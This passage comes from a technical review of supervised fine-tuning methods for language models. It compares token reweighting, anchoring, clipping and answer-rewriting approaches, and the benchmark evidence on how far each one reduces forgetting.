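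Gan and colleagues aim at unstable updates from unlikely tokens while keeping SFT's full strength elsewhere. Their method, Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), multiplies the update for a token by

$$C(p) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sg}(p) & \text{if } p < \tau \\ 1 & \text{if } p \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

with a threshold of about 0.7. An unfamiliar fact with a probability of 0.001 therefore receives a thousandth of the SFT update, exactly as in DFT. GFT also has a second component, which makes it closer to reinforcement learning. For each question it collects eight answers, normally one demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model itself. It scores them with a rule and gives each an advantage relative to the group.

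Most of the improvement comes from the groups. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.7 with SFT, 63.9 with the threshold rule alone, 66.0 with the groups alone and 70.5 with both. DFT scored 64.4 in the same paper, 0.5 points more than the threshold rule alone.

Gan and colleagues measured forgetting, but only for the complete GFT method. After training on mathematics, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 6.0 points on the science and technology part of MMLU under SFT and gained 2.9 under GFT. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it lost 7.6 points under SFT and 1.7 under GFT, and gained 1.8 under GRPO. GFT's use of the model's own samples and negative advantages could explain all of its improvement over SFT, so these results aren't evidence that the threshold rule reduces forgetting.

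A demonstration can also be a poor match as a whole. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, compute the average negative log-probability per token for each answer and standardise it within the batch, which gives a score $\hat{c}$. They then multiply the answer's DFT loss by

$$w = \exp\left(-\max(0, \hat{c})\right).$$

An answer no less likely than the batch average keeps its full DFT loss. An answer one standard deviation less likely than average gets a weight of 0.37, and one two standard deviations less likely gets 0.14. After a warm-up period, the method also replaces a few persistently unlikely answers with answers sampled from the model. It does not check whether the replacements are correct.

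The gain from the weights alone is small. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.58 with DFT, 32.25 with the weights, and 33.42 with the replacements as well. The last figure is uncertain because the paper's five benchmark scores for it average 36.7. Zhou and colleagues did not measure forgetting. Their weight relies on the same signal as DFT, so a demonstration full of unfamiliar facts loses influence twice, once token by token and again as a whole.

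### Entropy: conflict or uncertainty

A further signal is what the model would have written instead. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.05. The model may be unsure, with 19 other tokens equally likely, or it may be almost certain of one alternative with a probability of 0.95. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the second case a "confident conflict" and argue that training on such tokens is the main cause of forgetting. Their method, EAFT, weights each token's loss by the entropy $H_t$ of the model's 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum:

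$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}\,\log p_t$$

The table compares the weights for the two cases above and for a token the model already expects. It uses a threshold of 0.2 for ProFit and 0.7 for GFT's rule:

| | 0.05, with 19 equal alternatives | 0.05, with one rival at 0.95 | 0.95, with one rival at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| ProFit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
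| GFT's rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| EAFT | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Only EAFT distinguishes between the first two columns. SFT gives the demonstrated token's logit the same upward push of 0.95 in both cases. In the uncertain case, it pushes each of 19 alternatives down by 0.05, but in the conflict it pushes a single established answer down by 0.95, which is more likely to disturb something the model relies on elsewhere.

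Before building EAFT, the researchers tested this idea by masking tokens that fell in the lowest 15 per cent for both probability and entropy. The mask nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks. They then trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics answers that a much larger Qwen model had written and that were all correct. The table gives the change in the average mathematics score, followed by the change in the average of MMLU, IFEval and a Chinese test of pronoun resolution:

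| Model | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.1 / −4.6 | +0.7 / −1.5 | −4.8 / −3.0 | +1.0 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +22.7 / −3.2 | +9.8 / −3.9 | +11.5 / −4.1 | +21.7 / −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | +5.6 / −6.0 | +2.2 / −6.1 | +1.9 / −8.4 | +4.9 / −3.9 |

DFT did poorly in this direct test of whether it prevents forgetting. It forgot more than SFT on two of the three models and learned less mathematics on all three. EAFT forgot least on every model, and its gain in mathematics was within about a point of SFT's. Part of the evidence is narrow, because most of SFT's forgetting on Qwen3-4B came from the pronoun test, where its score fell by 10.7 points.

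The continuum doesn't predict DFT's result on mathematics, because these models were already competent at it. The quality of the training answers may explain the mismatch. Unlikely tokens in a large model's verified solutions are less often mistakes, so there is less to gain from ignoring them. DFT's lead over SFT also shrank when Wu and colleagues switched to better demonstrations.

EAFT doesn't reproduce DFT's successes either. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* trained three models on NuminaMath, the dataset where DFT had done best. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average mathematics score was 15.5 with SFT, 14.4 with EAFT and 32.8 with DFT. The pattern was much the same for the other two models. On general tests, EAFT scored at most one point higher than SFT, although neither method reduced the average below its starting level. The two weightings appear to solve different problems, since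 DFT helps a model ignore noisy demonstrations and EAFT helps it preserve its existing predictions.

That second property is a drawback when the model's belief is wrong. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" 0.02 and another city 0.01. The entropy is low, so EAFT gives "Canberra" a weight of about 0.05. Training would barely correct this model, although it would teach the answer at nearly full strength to a model that hesitated between many cities. Diao and colleagues report that EAFT also roughly matched SFT on medical and tool-using tasks, so such errors may be too rare in those datasets to matter.

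### Anchoring the model

Another approach keeps the token weights unchanged and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's failures to self-reinforcing drift. If two demonstrations start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, DFT gives the first twice the weight. Training then raises its probability faster, which increases its weight further, and the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. On medical questions, DFT moved much further from the initial model than the anchored version did.

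DFT's lower bound on expected reward is exact only when all demonstrations have the same probability, and it loosens as their probabilities diverge. The paper also proves that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the probabilities differ. Yet DFT often did worse than SFT on the medical tests, so a tighter bound does not reliably mean better accuracy.

The remedy adds a penalty for leaving the initial model $\pi_0$:

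$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ in the main experiments. This direction of KL suits DFT's habit of concentrating on one continuation. If the initial model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two words and training pushes the second down to 0.001, the divergence at that position is about 2.1 nats. The opposite direction of KL gave lower scores in the paper's comparison.

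The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with these average scores:

| Task and number of examples | Before training | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.38 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
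| Mathematics, 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.04 | 30.50 |

The large medical gain at 10,000 examples may not come from new medical knowledge. Training on ten times as many examples lowered the score slightly, which would be surprising if the model were learning facts from them. The initial model did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions, so anchored SFT may have taught it to use knowledge it already had. DFT's medical score is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.97 for the smaller dataset.

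Results on mathematics vary too. With 30,000 examples, DFT scored half a point higher than Anchored SFT. Gan and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Anchored SFT averaged 58.5 and DFT averaged 56.8, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Anchored SFT averaged 43.6 and DFT averaged 49.7.

The penalty requires the initial model's predictions throughout training. Keeping a separate copy of that model in memory raised memory use on LLaMA-2-7B from 38.96 to 88.02 GB and training time by about 24 per cent. LoRA avoids most of this overhead because it trains only a small set of added weights, and switching them off recovers the initial model. The LoRA version used 40.70 GB and scored 39.45 on the medical tests.

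Anchoring the model to its initial version might reduce forgetting, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically analyze which abilities a model might lose. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT had mixed effects, so we can't assume that the anchor reduces forgetting.

### Clipping the change

Proximal SFT (PSFT) borrows its restraint from PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compare each token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Because every demonstrated token counts as correct, the objective to maximise reduces to

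$$\min\left(r_t,\ 1+\epsilon\right), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})},$$

with $\epsilon = 0.28$. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 28 per cent, it contributes no gradient until the training program refreshes the old copy.

PSFT limits how fast any token's probability can rise. Unlike DFT, it doesn't favour tokens that the model already expects, because just after a refresh $r_t$ is 1 and every token gets its ordinary SFT update. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 can reach about 0.00128 before the first refresh. If it rose by the full 28 per cent each round, it would pass 0.5 after 26 rounds, whereas a fixed reference would stop it near 0.00128. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on AIME 2024 from 11.3 to only 13.0 with a fixed reference, but refreshing the reference every eight steps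 raised its score to 19.4.

The researchers trained that model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical reasoning traces. They then tested mathematics and seven other benchmarks, including IFEval:

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 37.98 | 59.85 | 73.94 |
| Qwen | SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 | 54.42 |
| Qwen | PSFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 73.03 |
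| Qwen | SFT warm-up, then PSFT | 48.17 | 58.53 | 55.07 |
| Llama | None | 20.11 | 52.70 | 78.10 |
| Llama | SFT | 36.80 | 50.49 | 33.45 |
| Llama | PSFT | 35.93 | 59.25 | 69.75 |
| Llama | SFT warm-up, then PSFT | 38.36 | 53.48 | 33.08 |

PSFT lost about one point in mathematics but kept most of the ability to follow instructions. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the SFT objective can reduce forgetting. The forgetting was specific to IFEval, as the average of the other six benchmarks rose under SFT in both models. The warm-up rows also suggest that ordinary SFT causes this forgetting early, and that clipping afterwards doesn't reverse it. Adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't work as well as PSFT, as IFEval still fell to 55.4 for Qwen and 34.2 for Llama.

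Clipping may not explain all of PSFT's benefit. PSFT would be identical to SFT if the old copy were refreshed at every step, yet with a refresh every four steps, Qwen still scored 72.1 on IFEval and 22.5 on AIME 2024, the latter slightly higher than with SFT. Changing the refresh interval also changed the batch size, and learning rate and batch size can affect forgetting on their own.

### Correcting the update after training

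DFT, ProFit and EAFT all multiply the loss on a demonstrated token by a number that is never negative. Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), point out that such a weight can shrink or enlarge the push towards the demonstrated token but can't reverse it. If a model has learned something harmful from SFT, these methods could at most have kept it from learning that. This limit applies only to the direct effect on one token's logits. Since all tokens share the same network, training on one can still undo what the model learned from another.

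To find out which parts of SFT do harm, the researchers trained a LoRA update on NuminaMath with ordinary SFT, then switched it off at selected positions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.5 on mathematics with the full update. Switching the update off where it had made the model's predictions less certain raised the average to 22.6, while switching it off where it had made them more certain lowered the average to 12.6. The harm thus tended to come from the part of the update that added uncertainty. This doesn't establish that DFT, ProFit or EAFT suppress the same thing, because the experiment acted on a finished update rather than on the tokens that each method discounts.

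Their proposal, SCALE, builds on this result. It freezes the model's original weights $W$ and the finished update $\Delta W$, and trains a small gate that decides how strongly to apply the update at each position and in each part of the network:

$$\text{output} = Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

Here $h$ is the input to that part of the network. A gate value $\lambda$ of 1 leaves SFT's effect unchanged, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Training adjusts the gates only to make the model's predictions on the training text more certain, using no information about whether an answer is right.

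SCALE averaged 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6 on mathematics for the three models, compared with 32.8, 37.5 and 34.7 for DFT. SCALE's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried 42 ranges for the gate and reported the one that did best on the test benchmarks. With one fixed range, the smallest model still averaged 37.8 over three training runs. Reversal mattered a great deal, since setting negative gates to zero in a trained model lowered its score from 37.1 to 20.1. The scores average 16 sampled answers, so some of SCALE's gain may also come from the model sampling less randomly, as may some of DFT's.

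SCALE's average on general tests stayed above the starting level for all three models, but scores on individual tests could still fall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 34.4 to 30.8, while its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 45.8 to 64.5.

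## Rewriting the training answers in the model's own words

Target rewriting changes the training answers but keeps the ordinary SFT loss, unlike DFT and its successors, which train on the original demonstrations with a modified loss. The model restates each demonstrated answer in its own words, and developers then fine-tune it on the restated version. If forgetting depends on how far the training answers are from what the model would have written, this should reduce it. Rewriting may also work better than reweighting when a demonstration contains a new fact, because it replaces only the unfamiliar wording around the fact and leaves the fact itself at full weight in the loss.

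### Rewriting with the answer in view

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method for models that can already follow instructions. They called it SDFT, but it differs from the 2026 method of that name, which samples new answers throughout training. It has three steps:

1. The initial model receives the question, the demonstrated answer and an instruction to use that answer as a guide and write its own response.
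2. For mathematics problems, a program compares the final result with the one in the demonstration. If they differ, the original answer stays in the dataset.
3. The model trains on the question and the chosen answer with ordinary SFT. The demonstration no longer appears in the prompt.

Here is an invented example. The question is what a £40 coat costs after a 15 per cent discount.

| | Answer |
|---|---|
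| Demonstration | 40 × 0.15 = 6; 40 − 6 = 34. Answer: 34 |
| Rewritten | To find the new price, we first work out the discount. 15% of £40 is £6, and subtracting this from £40 leaves £34. The answer is 34. |

Both versions end in 34, so the rewrite passes the check. A chat model would rarely open with a bare calculation, so SFT on the demonstration has to raise the probability of the first few tokens a lot, which may make the model terse in unrelated conversations. Training on the rewritten opening changes the model little.

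Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat using LoRA. The table shows scores on tool use (OpenFunctions), arithmetic (GSM8K) and code (HumanEval). It also gives the share of safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak suffix attached, and the share of AlpacaEval answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model:

| Trained on | Tool use | Arithmetic | Code | Safe | AlpacaEval |
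|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Tool use, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Tool use, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| Arithmetic, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Arithmetic, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Code, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Code, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

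With training on tool use, rewriting the answers prevented nearly all the forgetting, and the model learned slightly more than it did from the original answers. Rewriting helped less with code and arithmetic. Training on code destroyed most of the model's skill with tools whether or not the answers were rewritten, and with training on arithmetic, rewriting prevented only about a third of the loss in safety. When Yang and colleagues varied the proportion of rewritten answers in the data, forgetting fell as the proportion rose.

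The largest differences are on AlpacaEval, and they probably reflect style more than ability. GSM8K solutions are short, and a model that learns to write short answers will probably lose comparisons judged on general helpfulness. General knowledge barely changed with either kind of data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, after training models on 50,000 mathematics problems. With the original solutions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 2.9 points on mathematics and lost 8.0 on general tests. With Yang and colleagues' rewriting, it gained 0.9 and lost 4.9. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, rewriting reduced the gain from 4.8 points to 3.2 and the loss from 7.8 to 5.2. On average, rewriting cut forgetting by more than a third, but it cut learning by at least as much. Simply training less might give a similar trade-off.

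### Removing the unlikely tokens

A rewritten answer differs from the original in many ways, so it isn't obvious which of them protects the model. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, attribute the benefit to having fewer unlikely tokens. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so a token with probability 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5. They compared three alternatives to SFT on the given answers:

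- **Self-Output** samples 32 answers per question from the initial model and keeps correct ones. The model never sees the demonstration.
- **Rephrase** is Yang and colleagues' rewriting, with wrong final answers removed.
- **Selective token masking** trains on the original demonstration but ignores every token whose perplexity under the initial model is above 2.5. This removes between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens.

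They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on either short Python problems (MBPP) or competition mathematics (MATH), using LoRA throughout. The "other tasks" columns average their scores on four tests outside the training task:

| Training data | MBPP | Other tasks | MATH | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 50.7 | 31.4 | 57.6 |
| Given answers | 57.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 48.7 |
| Self-Output | 61.6 | 52.7 | 34.4 | 59.5 |
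| Rephrase | 54.1 | 49.2 | 32.9 | 59.1 |
| Given answers, masked | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.4 | 58.0 |

All three alternatives nearly eliminated forgetting. Masking needed no new text and took minutes of computation to prepare, whereas Self-Output took about 17 hours for MBPP and at least two days for MATH. This suggests that a model doesn't need to train on its own words as long as the training text contains few tokens to which it assigns low probability.

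However, ordinary SFT lowered scores even on the tasks it trained on, MBPP and MATH. The alternatives may therefore have only beaten poor SFT runs, and might not improve on good ones. After SFT on just 374 Python problems from MBPP, the GSM8K score fell from 72.6 to 18.5. So little training probably changed how the model writes its answers rather than erasing its ability to do arithmetic.

The masking experiments also raise doubts about whether unlikely tokens are the whole cause of forgetting. When the researchers trained the smaller Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, scores on other tasks fell by an average of 38.2 per cent of their starting level. Masking only the 6 per cent of tokens with a probability below 0.001 reduced this to 2.9 per cent, which supports the idea that a few very unlikely tokens cause most of the forgetting. But masking a random quarter of the tokens also reduced it, to 8.6 per cent,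 and masking the most likely quarter reduced it to 7.9 per cent. If unlikely tokens were the whole cause, masking the likely ones shouldn't have helped. Masking the least likely quarter worked best, with no forgetting.

Selective masking resembles ProFit but chooses which tokens to mask before training, so an unfamiliar fact stays excluded even if its probability under the model later rises. Self-Output can't teach such a fact either, because it needs the model to produce the right answer at least once in 32 attempts. Of the three, only Rephrase can in principle introduce information the model couldn't have generated itself.

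### Measuring whether an answer fits the model

The model writes the new answer given the question $x$, the demonstration $y^*$ and an instruction, but is then trained to produce that answer given only $x$. The rewrite is therefore a sample from $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \text{instruction})$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial model, and not from $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$. An answer that is natural when the prompt includes the demonstration and instruction can be odd when it contains only the question.

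Wang, Liu and colleagues train the rewriter to close this gap. They add a small set of weights to the model and use GRPO to reward rewrites that are correct, likely under $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$ and different from one another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these rewrites raised its mathematics score by 2.2 points and lowered its score on general tests by 2.0, a much better trade-off than plain rewriting. But the rewriter needed 50,000 further problems with checkable answers and a large model to judge the reasoning. The same resources could be used to run reinforcement learning on the task directly, although in this comparison GRPO alone gained only 0.9 points on mathematics, with the same drop on general tests.

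Another way to judge a rewrite is token by token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, score each token by its centred log-likelihood:

$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(y_t) + H_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the next token given only the question and the answer so far, and $H_t$ is the entropy of that distribution. Since entropy is the average of $-\log p_t$ over tokens drawn from that distribution, $\varphi_t$ averages exactly zero on text sampled from the model. A strongly negative score means the token is much more surprising than the average token the model would sample at that point.

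In the two cases that illustrated EAFT, the demonstrated token had a probability of 0.05, or a log-probability of −3.0. If 19 other tokens split the remaining probability equally, the entropy is 3.0 and the score is zero. If a single other token has all of the remaining 0.95, the entropy is only 0.2 and the score is −2.8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this score best separates the model's own text from other text, by a standard signal-to-noise measure, among scores that add to the log-probability a correction depending only on the distribution. In their tests, most tokens looked alike in both kinds of text. The difference came from a small number of outliers, many of them conjunctions and transitional words.

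The average score on outside text equals minus its KL divergence from the model only when that text is as varied as the model's own. They state the equality without this condition and conclude that the average can never be positive. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a demonstrator always picks the first. The average score is then +0.16, although the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. The measure detects surprising text but not text that is more predictable than the model's own.

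### Hinted Decoding

By this measure, plain rewrites don't fit the model well even when they look right to a human reader. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two sets of predictions from the same model while it writes. The imitator, $p_I$, sees the question and the demonstration. The plain model, $p_m$, sees only the question. Hinted Decoding picks each token from a blend of the two, rescaled to add up to one:

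$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_I + \lambda \log p_m, \qquad \lambda = \min(1, \beta H_I)$$

$H_I$ is the imitator's entropy and $\beta$ is a setting. In the coat example, the imitator may spread its probability over "To", "First" and "The" as the opening word. Its entropy is then high, so the plain model's prediction determines the choice. After "15% of £40 is £", the imitator puts almost all its probability on "6", so its prediction counts for more. Content therefore tends to come from the demonstration and style from the plain model.

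With $\beta = 10$, the plain model takes over completely once the imitator's entropy reaches 0.1 nats. That threshold is low, since even a split of 0.98 to 0.02 has an entropy of about 0.098. At this setting the text closely resembled the model's normal writing, but a larger $\beta$ also makes the demonstration less likely to correct a mistake.

The model may reach a wrong result in its reasoning and then copy the right one from the demonstration, so the answer passes a check despite the faulty reasoning. To prevent this, Hinted Decoding switches to the plain model when the final answer begins. The plain model usually outputs whatever result the reasoning led to, and a program can then discard the answer if it is wrong.

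The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They first let the model try each problem and rewrote solutions only for those it got wrong. They also searched for the best learning rate for each method. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Other mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 52.3 | 61.8 |
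| Given solutions | 30.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 |
| Own correct solutions, best of 16 | 34.2 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Own correct solutions and plain rewrites | 35.1 | 52.4 | 60.3 |
| Own correct solutions and Hinted Decoding | 36.6 | 53.4 | 60.3 |

Hinted Decoding improved learning more than it reduced forgetting. It turned a loss on competition mathematics into a gain of 3.2 points, but reduced forgetting on general reasoning only from 1.9 points to 1.5. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0.5 lowered the competition mathematics score to 33.2, so the blend has to depend on entropy to work.

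The same score also leads to a new loss, In-Distribution Finetuning (IDFT):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDFT}} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t^{\gamma_t}\log p_t, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\varphi_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the demonstrated token's probability and $L$ is the answer's length. When $\varphi_t$ is zero, the weight is $p_t$, as in DFT. For the token at 0.05 with one rival at 0.95, $\gamma_t$ is about 16 and the weight is almost zero. Like EAFT, IDFT would therefore barely correct a confident false belief, unless clipping limits $\varphi_t$. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on NuminaMath, IDFT did better than SFT, DFT and EAFT on mathematics, and often matched or exceeded SFT on general tests. IDFT made less difference on answers from Hinted Decoding, presumably because the rewriting had already removed most of the surprising tokens. Trained on these answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.2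 on competition mathematics with IDFT and 36.6 with ordinary SFT.

### MixSD and new facts

Mathematics suits this approach because the model can often solve the problem itself. *MIXSD* (2026) tests the same general idea on invented facts, which no model could know. It hypothesises that forgetting arises token by token, because learning a token the model was already likely to produce takes only a small change to its weights, while learning an unlikely one forces changes in directions that other abilities depend on.

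The method, MixSD, also uses the model's predictions with and without the answer in view, but it chooses between them at random. At each position, it shows the model the answer with probability $1-\lambda$ and hides it with probability $\lambda$. In both cases, the model continues the text generated so far. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the resulting text. At $\lambda = 0$, this is plain rewriting.

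Suppose the new fact is "Mira Tolland works for the Halden Institute", where both names are invented. The two sets of predictions roughly agree for most of this sentence, so it matters little which one supplies the token, but they differ at "Halden". With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the answers will at first name some other employer. This can still teach the fact if the wrong names vary, because "Halden" then remains the most common continuation and a model that picks its most likely token will produce it.

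The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on facts about 50 invented entities. Each cell gives recall of the new facts, followed by the average score on five old tasks in mathematics, code and general knowledge:

| Model | Before | SFT | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0 / 56.5 | 99 / 14.3 | 96 / 8.6 | 100 / 39.9 | 97 / 40.3 | 71 / 36.1 |
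| 4B | 0 / 82.6 | 100 / 43.2 | 99 / 76.4 | 94 / 74.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 85 / 79.9 |
| 8B | 0 / 72.2 | 100 / 46.1 | 100 / 66.7 | 99 / 70.0 | 97 / 72.4 | 73 / 70.8 |

This is strong evidence that changing the answers can reduce forgetting while still letting the model learn new facts. At $\lambda=0.5$, the 8-billion-parameter model learned 97 per cent of the facts and lost nothing on average, whereas it lost 26 points with SFT. At $\lambda=0.7$ it learned far fewer facts, as expected once wrong names outnumber the right one.

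Mixing is riskier when the model has to learn a procedure. In another experiment, the models learned invented operations on digits from worked examples. The largest model got 89.1 per cent of new test cases right at $\lambda=0.3$ but only 52.0 per cent at $\lambda=0.5$. One wrong digit can make a whole calculation wrong, and the model then learns from the later steps to continue from the error.

The smallest model's results don't fully fit the hypothesis. Its plain rewrites contained fewer unlikely tokens than the original answers, yet training on them caused more forgetting than SFT on the originals. Training on text that is likely under the initial model therefore isn't enough to protect old abilities.

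The researchers also looked at how the models failed. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU named invented entities unrelated to the question. Nearly all the rest were short, template-like replies. Only 0.4 per cent were coherent attempts that reached the wrong answer, compared with at least 71 per cent under MixSD. Much of the damage from SFT was thus to the model's tendency to answer the question asked, and perhaps not to its knowledge.

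To test the part of the hypothesis about weights, the researchers estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight. The total size of the weight change correlated only weakly with forgetting ($r$ between 0.02 and 0.34), while the share of the change that fell on sensitive weights correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82). This agrees with the results of Subspace Tuning. However, they estimated sensitivity using questions from the same benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, which probably raised the second correlation.

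### When rewriting changes the content

A model that restates an answer can also introduce mistakes. In one sample from Yang and colleagues' appendix, the original answer correctly explains how to take part of a list in Python. The rewrite adds that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second from last, and that `a[1:3:2]` returns the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, when it returns only the one at position 1. The check on final answers couldn't catch these errors because an explanation has no final answer to compare.

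Such mistakes are more likely when the model doesn't understand the material. The small Gemma 2 2B scored 28.1 before training on MATH, 21.7 after training on the original solutions, and 20.0 after training on its own rewrites. The larger Llama 3 8B improved with rewrites. For both models, Wu, Tam and colleagues had removed rewrites with wrong final answers but hadn't checked the steps in between.

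Keeping the original answer whenever a rewrite fails avoids the worst errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep the model's own solution if it is correct, ask the model to solve the problem again with guidance if it isn't, and use the demonstration only if that fails too. But the problems that reach the last stage are the ones the model finds hardest, so the demonstrations it could learn the most from stay in their original, unfamiliar words.

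For answers without a checkable result, *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original. The method has a rewriting stage followed by a form of on-policy distillation. In the first stage, the model rewrites the demonstration, and a separate network turns both versions into vectors. If the vectors aren't similar enough, the method keeps the original. Otherwise another model produces several merged versions of the two, and a panel of judge models picks the one most consistent with the original. The similarity test should catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but it may miss a changed number or a dropped "not", which hardly alters the vector of a long text. The judges offer some protection against such errors.

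The researchers tested this stage on its own by running ordinary SFT on the merged answers. They report scores for SmolLM3-3B in three domains, each with a test of the new material and IFEval:

| Domain | New material: original → merged | IFEval: original → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Law and government | 12.8 → 13.7 | 25.1 → 28.3 |
| Science | 8.3 → 10.0 | 23.5 → 27.2 |
| Culture | 13.1 → 14.8 | 25.3 → 25.3 |

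The initial model scored 31.2 on IFEval, so merging recovered about half of the loss in two domains and none in the third. The scores on new material are consistent with test sets of roughly 60 to 120 questions. If the sets were that size, each gain is one extra correct answer. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues' rewriting did no better than SFT overall, changing IFEval by between −1.1 and +0.4 points on the three models, averaged over five domains. Merged answers are partly in another model's words, so their advantage over plain rewrites may come from better content rather than a closer match to the student.

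### Samples that go out of date

Even a perfect rewrite matches only the model that wrote it. Thinking Machines Lab tested the limiting case, in which the training answers are the model's own and nobody has changed them. The researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat requests, and ran SFT on them with the same model. One would expect nothing to happen, because the average SFT update is zero when the answers come from the current model:

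$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Instead, the model's score on IFEval fell. When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, the score eventually stopped falling but didn't recover.

Their explanation is that the update is zero only on average. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time. A batch of ten samples might contain eight yeses, and training on it pushes the model above 70 per cent. From then on, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the saved samples, so the training is off-policy and the errors can build up.

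This explanation seems right about the first step but incomplete. About 70 per cent of the saved samples are still yeses, so later batches should tend to pull the model back, and a lasting decline needs another cause. The random pushes might be large enough to disturb other abilities before the correction comes, or the model might learn the particular answers in the dataset, as probably happened in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs. Both effects depend on the learning rate. The researchers write that any practical learning rate above zero lowers the score, but the experiment they show uses only one, which they had chosen for its practical performance on another task, so it can't show whether a lower rate would have preserved the score.

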